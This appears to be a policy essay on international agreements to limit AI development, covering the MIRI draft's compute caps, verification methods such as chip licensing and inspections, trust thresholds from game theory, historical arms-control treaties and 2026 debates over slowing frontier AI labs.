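Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, apply similar ideas to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. They want to delay such AI until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this agreement.

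The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, states would ban training runs.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a run before it started.
- For models that existed before the agreement, states would ban further training above 10^23 operations.

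States would also have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Coalition staff would track new chips from the factory onwards. The agreement would restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. To check that states comply with these research limits, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers.

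The time a cluster needs to reach the banned level is the number of operations divided by the cluster's speed. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. They also set deadlines for finding clusters of each size:

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
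| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline is close to the breakout time, much as the IAEA's detection times are meant to match its conversion times. This again leaves almost no time to respond. A large data centre could exceed the limit within hours, so inspectors would have to be there permanently.

Crossing the limit would not by itself produce a superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the amount of training used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that clearly was not one. The true breakout time is therefore longer than the table shows, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Destroying the chips and their factories might extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided against this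 because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

Suspected secret sites are harder to deal with. Once the coalition's council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. By then, a cluster of 10,000 chips could have nearly finished a banned training run. The council must also agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. An AI agreement would do better to copy that rule.

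### Chips that need several states' permission

A state might also announce that it is leaving the agreement and throw the inspectors out. The draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal or destruction of the state's large clusters, but a government that has decided to race ahead could ignore both. Scher and colleagues therefore mention two stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing permission.

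The switches would let each state cripple the other's AI industry, and so would a licence that both had to sign. A k-of-n scheme could avoid this. If any three of five states could renew a licence, it would take three to unlock a state's chips, and three to disable them by refusing to sign. The signatories would have to be independent, because three close allies could act together to control everyone's chips.

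*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes licences that let a chip perform a fixed amount of computation before it needs new permission. This is safer than a licence that expires on a set date. A 30-day licence would let 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, or 260 times the MIRI limit. To keep such a cluster below the limit, the signatories would have to issue licences that last no more than about 2.8 hours. Aguirre also suggests that each chip connect only to chips on an approved list, so that nobody could secretly combine small clusters into a large one.

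Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, but Scher and colleagues think controls that could withstand a state would take two to five years to develop. Their caution seems justified, because a government that holds the chips can spend as long as it likes taking them apart in its own laboratories. The chip's manufacturer is another possible weakness. If it can install software that skips the licence check, it can unlock the chips on its own, and so can any government that controls the manufacturer.

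### Proving a limit without revealing everything

States are reluctant to let rivals inspect data centres that may hold military secrets, valuable models or citizens' private data. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes "structured transparency", in which technical controls limit what each party can learn. The tools include removing sensitive details, limiting the number and type of questions an inspector can ask, and using AI to search data for specific threats. States could then show that they were keeping an arms control agreement without revealing everything about their forces. Drexler acknowledges that such systems would be hard to make reliable and trustworthy.

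In a data centre, the operator might record every job its chips run, divide the records into short segments and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the job, but it would no longer match if the operator altered the record. Inspectors would choose some segments at random, and a sealed machine would rerun those calculations. The inspectors would learn only whether the results match and whether the job was allowed.

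If a banned training run made up 2% of the segments, checking 150 of them would give a 95% chance of finding part of it. But the operator could leave the run out of the records, so inspectors would also have to measure the chips' total activity, for example from their electricity use, and check that the recorded jobs account for all of it. The IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations applies here too.

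The sealed machine is the weak point. Nuclear engineers have worked for years on a similar device, an "information barrier", which would measure a warhead and show only whether it was genuine. Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, argue that engineers can probably make such a device work and keep it from leaking secrets, but they doubt that inspectors could ever trust one that the inspected state built and operated. If the inspectors built it, the host would worry that it was a spying device. The two sides could build several together and choose at random which to use and which to take apart, but this works only if both can recognise a hidden change.

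### A computing cap that has to shrink

A limit on computing power works only if dangerous models need a great deal of it, and they need less every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. To keep the most capable permitted model at the same level, the cap would have to halve every

12 × ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 4.6 months.

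A cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. The largest cluster exempt from monitoring would have to shrink from 16 chips to about three after a year, and to one chip after 19 months. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, and eventually home computers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a computing threshold requires the parties to verify all computing power above it and to specify which chips to track. The paper's analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer chips. At the current rate of progress, an agreement could not exclude consumer chips for long.

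Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold progress a year, which would halve the cap about every 7.6 months. This progress is the main reason they want to restrict research. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have reduced the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would cut the time 16 chips need from two years to about 100 days, possibly without warning.

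Progress might slow under an agreement, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. But restrictions on research are much harder to verify than restrictions on chips, since a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. A designer should assume the cap will have to shrink, and should decide in advance who can lower it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change.

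Many proposed caps are also too high to begin with. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these were among the most capable in the world when they appeared. Aguirre's suggested cap starts at 10^27, so it would not have stopped any of them. The MIRI limit is a thousand times lower, at 10^24. But if algorithms improve sixfold each year, a model similar to one that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^24 in about two years and seven months.

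Breakout time can shrink even if algorithms stay the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a leading country and a follower pause AI development but keep adding computing power. The follower starts six months behind. If it broke the agreement at once, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns a lot by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a secret project would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

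Gan assumes that monitoring discovers a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of discovering it within w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

For a 90% chance of detection within 12 months, inspectors would need to discover such projects in about five months on average. If the breakout time fell to 5.7 months, they would need to discover them in an average of two and a half months, even if the response were immediate.

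Gan's figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of any real country's abilities. In the same model, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would overtake the leader for a while, but the leader would still finish first after resuming its work. How much the follower could gain therefore depends on what it could do with a temporary lead.

### Hidden sites and stolen weights

Very large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of this size. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government could also hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so they suggest that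 inspectors visit every aluminium smelter.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to train a model with 10^26 operations. If algorithms improved sixfold in a year, the cluster could train an equally capable model in about 195 days, and after a second such year, in about a month. A site too small to matter when states sign an agreement may therefore become dangerous while the agreement is still in force. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025, enough for at least 100 such sites.

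A state that steals a finished model does not need to train one, so its breakout time is the time it takes to copy the file and find chips to run it on. A strict limit on outgoing data, like the hypothetical laboratory's, can stretch the copying from hours to almost two years. Governments that rely on a training cap therefore also have to make sure laboratories protect their weights.

Some of the proposed controls would not stop a thief from running a stolen model. Scher and colleagues, for example, suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would make training impractical but still let the chips run a model. The researchers acknowledge that once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run, an agreement has to control how states use models as well as how they train them. They think limits on use are much harder to verify, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop before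 such a model exists.

### Inspections that reassure without detecting

Johnston and Warner, who tested security devices at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, use the term "security theatre" for measures that look protective but would do little against a determined opponent. Such measures can be useful in arms control, because they build trust and get inspectors into buildings where they may notice other things. They become dangerous when governments mistake them for real security.

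They list 25 warning signs, such as great urgency, a technology that its promoters badly want to succeed, and a lack of testing by anyone who thinks like an attacker. By their count, 17 of these typically apply to information barriers and 16 to tamper-evident seals, but only six to rules that require two people. The counts rest on their judgement and treat every sign as equally important, so the counts are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what will fail. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would probably be in a hurry and badly want it to work, so at least those two signs would apply.

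Strong inspections in one place do not make up for weak ones elsewhere. As Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors catch 95% of banned runs at declared data centres but only 30% of those at hidden sites, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30%, however much inspections at the declared data centres improve.

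Johnston and Warner recommend that independent sceptics try to defeat a measure early, while its designers can still change it. Before relying on an AI agreement, each state could have a team hide several clusters of 1,000 chips on its own territory and challenge the other side's inspectors to find them. The teams should include people who have smuggled chips or built data centres. They should keep the clusters running, since an idle chip gives off no heat for a satellite to detect.

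## Whether bounded losses make agreements last

Even good inspectors miss some breaches, so every government that signs an arms agreement accepts some risk that the other side will cheat. How much risk it can accept depends on how much it could lose. A government can sign with a partner it only half trusts if the worst breach would set its country back a few months, but a small doubt is reason enough to stay out if one hidden breach could end its country's independence.

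Limiting losses arguably makes agreements last. States often refuse to cooperate because they fear exploitation. If they could lose less by being exploited, they would need less trust to cooperate. An agreement that requires little trust can survive a false alarm or a change of government that would end one requiring more.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. Jervis argues that fear of exploitation drives this dilemma more than anything else, and that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore minor disturbances on the Continent because it would still have time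 to stop a real aggressor. Austria had strong neighbours and no such margin, so it claimed a right to interfere in the politics of smaller states.

Jervis also warned that if a state becomes safe by growing much stronger than the rest, it can use that safety to exploit them, and they will arm in response. A useful bound therefore limits what each party can do to the others, as well as what the others can do to it.

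### The trust threshold

Suppose two states each decide whether to keep an agreement. What one of them gains depends on both choices:

| | The other keeps the agreement | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps it | R | S |
| This state breaks it | T | P |

Let q be this state's estimate of the probability that the other will keep the agreement. Keeping it yields qR + (1 − q)S on average, and breaking it yields qT + (1 − q)P. If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

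q ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. P − S is how much a party loses by keeping the agreement, rather than breaking it, when its partner cheats, and R − T is how much it gains by keeping the agreement when its partner does too.

In this example, two parties each get R = 4 if both keep an agreement and P = 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets T = 3 and the other gets S. When being cheated is a disaster, with S = −9, a party does better by keeping the agreement only if the chance that the other will keep it is above 10/11, or 91%. If a loss bound raises S to 0, that threshold falls to 50%.

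A weaker bound that raises S from −9 to −4 halves the extra loss but lowers the threshold only to 83%. The threshold falls to 50% when the extra loss equals the extra gain. The designer can achieve this by reducing the loss or by making cooperation more valuable. With S still at −9, raising R from 4 to 13 brings the threshold to 50%.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) around the minimum level of trust that states need to cooperate. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd was mainly interested in how states raise trust by making concessions that an aggressor would avoid. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. Limiting possible losses lowers the trust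 that states need. It also makes such concessions less risky, because a state that goes first has less to lose if nobody follows.

Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so any long agreement will face changes of government. Suppose a state is 95% confident in its partner, but its confidence falls to 70% when the partner elects a new leader. The state now has reason to leave the agreement if its threshold is 91%, but it can stay if its threshold is 50%.

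High trust thresholds also make agreements fragile because each side has to guess what the other believes. Suppose two states each need 91% trust to keep an agreement, and one suspects there is a 10% chance that the other's trust has fallen below that level. The other would then break the agreement, so the first can be at most 90% sure that the other will keep it, which is less than the 91% it needs. With a threshold of 50%, the suspected chance would have to be more than 50% to have the same effect. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses how such uncertainty can lead to conflict even between states that might otherwise cooperate.

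Leaders act on the danger they perceive, so a limit on losses helps only if they believe in it. Jervis describes how American officials disagreed about a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, and supporters thought that would make catastrophe almost certain.

### When cheating pays more than keeping faith

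The formula requires R to be greater than T, which means that a state would rather cooperate with an honest partner than exploit it. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If T is greater, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. With R = 3 and T = 4, a state that is certain that its partner will cooperate still does better by cheating, and raising S doesn't change that.

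*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because even the winner would risk provoking a war, losing control of its AI and handing enormous power to whoever ran the project. In the paper's illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing against a rival 1, and holding back while the rival races 0. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it believes the chance that its rival will also hold back is above only 11%.

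But bounding losses matters much more in another example from the same paper, because falling behind is so much worse. In this example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it regards as equally disastrous. It therefore races. Holding back is safer only if the chance of China going ahead is below 10%, so the United States would need 90% trust that China will hold back too. If other states could reliably stop four out of five secret projects, a 50% chance of China trying would mean only a 10% chance of it succeeding, so the United States would need only 50% trust.

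The claim that leaders value mutual restraint (R) above winning (T) also depends on their believing the dangers are real. In September 2026, President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A president who believes this has much less reason to prefer mutual restraint.

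When T is greater than R, cooperation can still last if the parties expect to deal with each other again. Suppose a state that cheats gains T once, after which both sides defect for good. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping faith for good is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping faith is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

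Suppose a state gets R = 3 in each round when both sides comply, P = 1 when both cheat, and T = 10 when it alone cheats. To keep complying, it has to value the next round at 78% or more of the present one. Cutting T to 4 lowers this threshold to 33%, which makes a large difference to a leader who may soon leave office. The formula doesn't include S, the payoff to a state that complies while the other cheats, so a designer has to reduce what a cheat can gain, for instance by detecting breaches sooner.

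However, S matters indirectly, because a victim has to survive to retaliate. Drexler's essay *Coercive Cooperation* values mutual security at 95 for each side, domination at 100 for the winner and subjection at −100 for the loser. If the uncertain results of a race average zero, then under the formula, a state needs to value the future at only 5% of the present. But a state that has suffered total defeat cannot punish anyone, so there may be no next round. Limiting the damage from a first betrayal keeps the victim able to retaliate.

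### Limited stakes inside a country

Constitutions also limit losses by dividing power. In *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison assumed that officials would be ambitious and proposed giving each branch the means to resist the others. Under the American constitution, a president can veto bills but cannot pass them, and needs Congress to provide money. Citizens who distrust a new president risk less by obeying the government, because one election does not give the winner control of everything.

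Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that parties accept losing an election because they expect to do better by waiting for the next one than by fighting. Suppose a term in office is worth 10 to a party and a term out of office is worth −2. A defeated party with a 40% chance of winning the next election can expect +0.8 over two terms if it waits. If it attempts a coup with an even chance of success, where success is worth 10 and failure −20, it can expect −5. But if the winners jail their opponents and confiscate their property, so that a term out of office is worth −12, waiting yields −15.2 and the coup becomes the better choice.

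Barry Weingast used a similar argument to explain American politics before the Civil War in *Political Stability and Civil War* (1998). For most of the three decades before 1850, free and slave states had equal numbers in the Senate, so each side could block laws that threatened it. California's admission in 1850 ended the balance. Ten years later, Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave states, and southern states began to secede. The case supports the claim that limited stakes help an agreement last. But this agreement harmed millions of enslaved people who had no say in it, so a designer also has to consider whose losses the bound leaves out.

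Courts and police make agreements inside a country easier to enforce, but they can't force an army to accept an election result. In that case, a constitution depends on the parties' own interest in keeping it, much as a treaty does.

### Secrets, small breaches and shallow promises

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring strict enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to help an attacker. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, as described by Katzke and Futerman, found that this problem is worst for technologies that are widespread in the economy and whose military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Katzke and Futerman accept that this describes AI in general, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out. That looks less likely now that companies sell their most capable models to ordinary customers.

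Limiting a state's possible losses can reduce how much inspectors need to see, because the state can cooperate with less trust in its partner. Suppose it starts with 40% trust, and honest partners always pass inspection. If the partner passes, trust rises to 91% only if inspectors would have caught 93% of cheats, but it rises to 50% if they would have caught one in three. Limiting losses helps most when a state can do so through measures at home, such as protecting its own model weights. If the limit depends on inspecting the rival's chips, the problem of secrecy returns.

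Bounding losses might also encourage minor cheating. A victim that can absorb a small breach may decide that punishing it is not worth a crisis, and the cheat can then commit another, as Iran did when it exceeded the limits on its uranium programme step by step. States can reduce this risk by counting breaches together and agreeing on small penalties in advance. World Trade Organization rules let an injured member retaliate in proportion to the harm, which suits tariffs because everyone can see them. Hidden breaches need larger penalties, because if a breach is worth 1 to the cheat and inspectors catch one in five, the penalty has to exceed 5 to deter cheating.

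George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may keep most of their treaties only because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. On this view, agreements that require large changes give states more reason to cheat and therefore need stronger enforcement. If a designer limits losses by having states promise little, the agreement may last without achieving anything.

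The objection is correct about agreements of that kind, but states can make a large change in small steps. If two states each give up 100 weapons, ten at a time, and check after every round, the one that keeps its word can fall at most ten weapons behind. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 missiles over three years, with inspections along the way. It abolished a whole class of weapon, so it was not a shallow agreement. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

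Proceeding in steps works less well for AI, because a single theft of model weights can give away everything at once unless a limit on outgoing data slows the theft.

### When power or ambitions change

A bound that suits all parties when they sign may not suit them ten years later. In 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3 and not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Japan could accept a smaller fleet partly because its rivals would have no strong new bases from which to attack it. But Japanese leaders came to want more than safety. They gave notice in 1934 that Japan would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

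The trust threshold explains why the bound was not enough. The bound had raised S for Japan, but by the 1930s Japan's leaders had come to value T much more. Regular revisions can correct a limit that has become outdated, for example when better algorithms shorten a state's breakout time, but they can't satisfy a government that now prefers domination to security.

### Stability by threat of sabotage

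In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that treaties limiting AI would work, because armed forces want the capabilities such treaties would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They argue that states already restrain one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by spying and covert interference, then by open cyberattacks and, if these fail, possibly by bombing data centres.

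The threat of sabotage lowers T, the expected payoff from attempting dominance. Suppose dominance is worth 10, mutual restraint 3 and a failed project 0. If rivals would stop four projects out of five, an attempt at dominance is worth only 2 on average, less than restraint. The threat requires no treaty, which helps when governments refuse to negotiate. Defending a project would also be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

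But sabotage does not limit the damage from the response to it, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes covert attacks easier to hide. For the same reason, an ordinary failure could look like an attack, and the state that suffered it might retaliate against an innocent rival. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were losing an AI race regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Drexler warns in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that a state convinced it was losing might consider nuclear options.

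Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce these dangers by placing data centres far from cities, making clear which acts would provoke which responses, and agreeing not to fortify the centres. They model the last proposal on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. The United States left that treaty in 2002. A standoff based on sabotage therefore still depends partly on agreements that can end.

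Agreements with bounded losses and the threat of sabotage may work best together. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to give states leverage to demand inspections, and they do not intend the standoff to last for decades. Inspections could show that a suspicious data centre is harmless before anyone attacks it. If states had to choose one approach, the agreement would be safer, because a mistaken inspection does much less harm than a mistaken strike.

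### The debate over pacing AI

American AI companies face a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

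The trust threshold gives part of the answer. A laboratory that slows down alone gets S, because its rivals overtake it. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called this very substantial when leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Sacks is partly right, since the delay shows that a company can slow down somewhat without permission, but it is much harder to keep doing so if rivals don't slow down too.

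Amodei set out a more detailed plan on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main elements. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, accept independent testing, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The government could block models it judged unsafe.

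If laboratories produce three generations of models a year, one that observed the wait while its rivals ignored it would fall six to nine months behind, easily enough to lose the lead. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but much of this risk remains because they would police themselves. Amodei therefore wants a law that would penalise laboratories for ignoring the wait, reducing both what they could gain and what a laboratory that complied could lose. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted in early December that Congress had still passed no new law.

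Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb but a small company with many specialised models cannot. This is a strong objection to applying the same rules to everyone, but Congress could answer much of it by exempting models that could not cause a loss above some limit, whoever makes them. WLRN reports that the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July, instead bases its audit and assessment requirements on a company's revenue and resources. That protects small companies, but they can also make dangerous models, so capability would be a better test than revenue.

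Others suspect capture for the opposite reason, because they think the rules would be too weak. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, who says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

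American law cannot bind Chinese laboratories, so the United States as a whole could still lose by waiting. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason, and wants tighter export controls on AI chips to preserve the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his September plan also called for democratic governments to try to coordinate with rivals.

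The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would refuse a pause only because he fears that others would cheat, limiting the damage from cheating could change his mind. But he also says that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. If he would reject a pause even with every country taking part, limiting that damage will not persuade him.

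### Who limits the enforcer

Any law or treaty that stops actors from cheating gives power to whoever enforces it. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could also use that power to favour one company or punish a critic. Madison saw the same difficulty, and wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself.

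An agreement can also limit the damage its enforcer can do. One group could assess the danger, and an official could then order a company to halt. The order would lapse after 14 days unless a court confirmed it. If the official acted alone and for bad reasons, the company would lose two weeks. The official should not be able to seize the model weights or hand them to a competitor, because no court could reverse that. Repeated orders would need their own limit, since a new halt every two weeks could close the company.

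Evaluators need limits too. The blogger thezvi asks who would audit the companies' risk reports, and says that laboratories have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If one team had full access to every laboratory, a thief who recruited a member could steal from the whole industry. Separate teams would better limit the losses from a theft, but they might apply different standards.

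The same trust threshold applies to a company or state deciding whether to accept an enforcer, but S is now what it would lose if the enforcer abused its power. An opposition party may soon govern under an official it did not choose, and a foreign state may have to accept a body in which its rivals have votes. Both would need much less trust to accept a halt that lapses after 14 days than one that lasts until the enforcer ends it.
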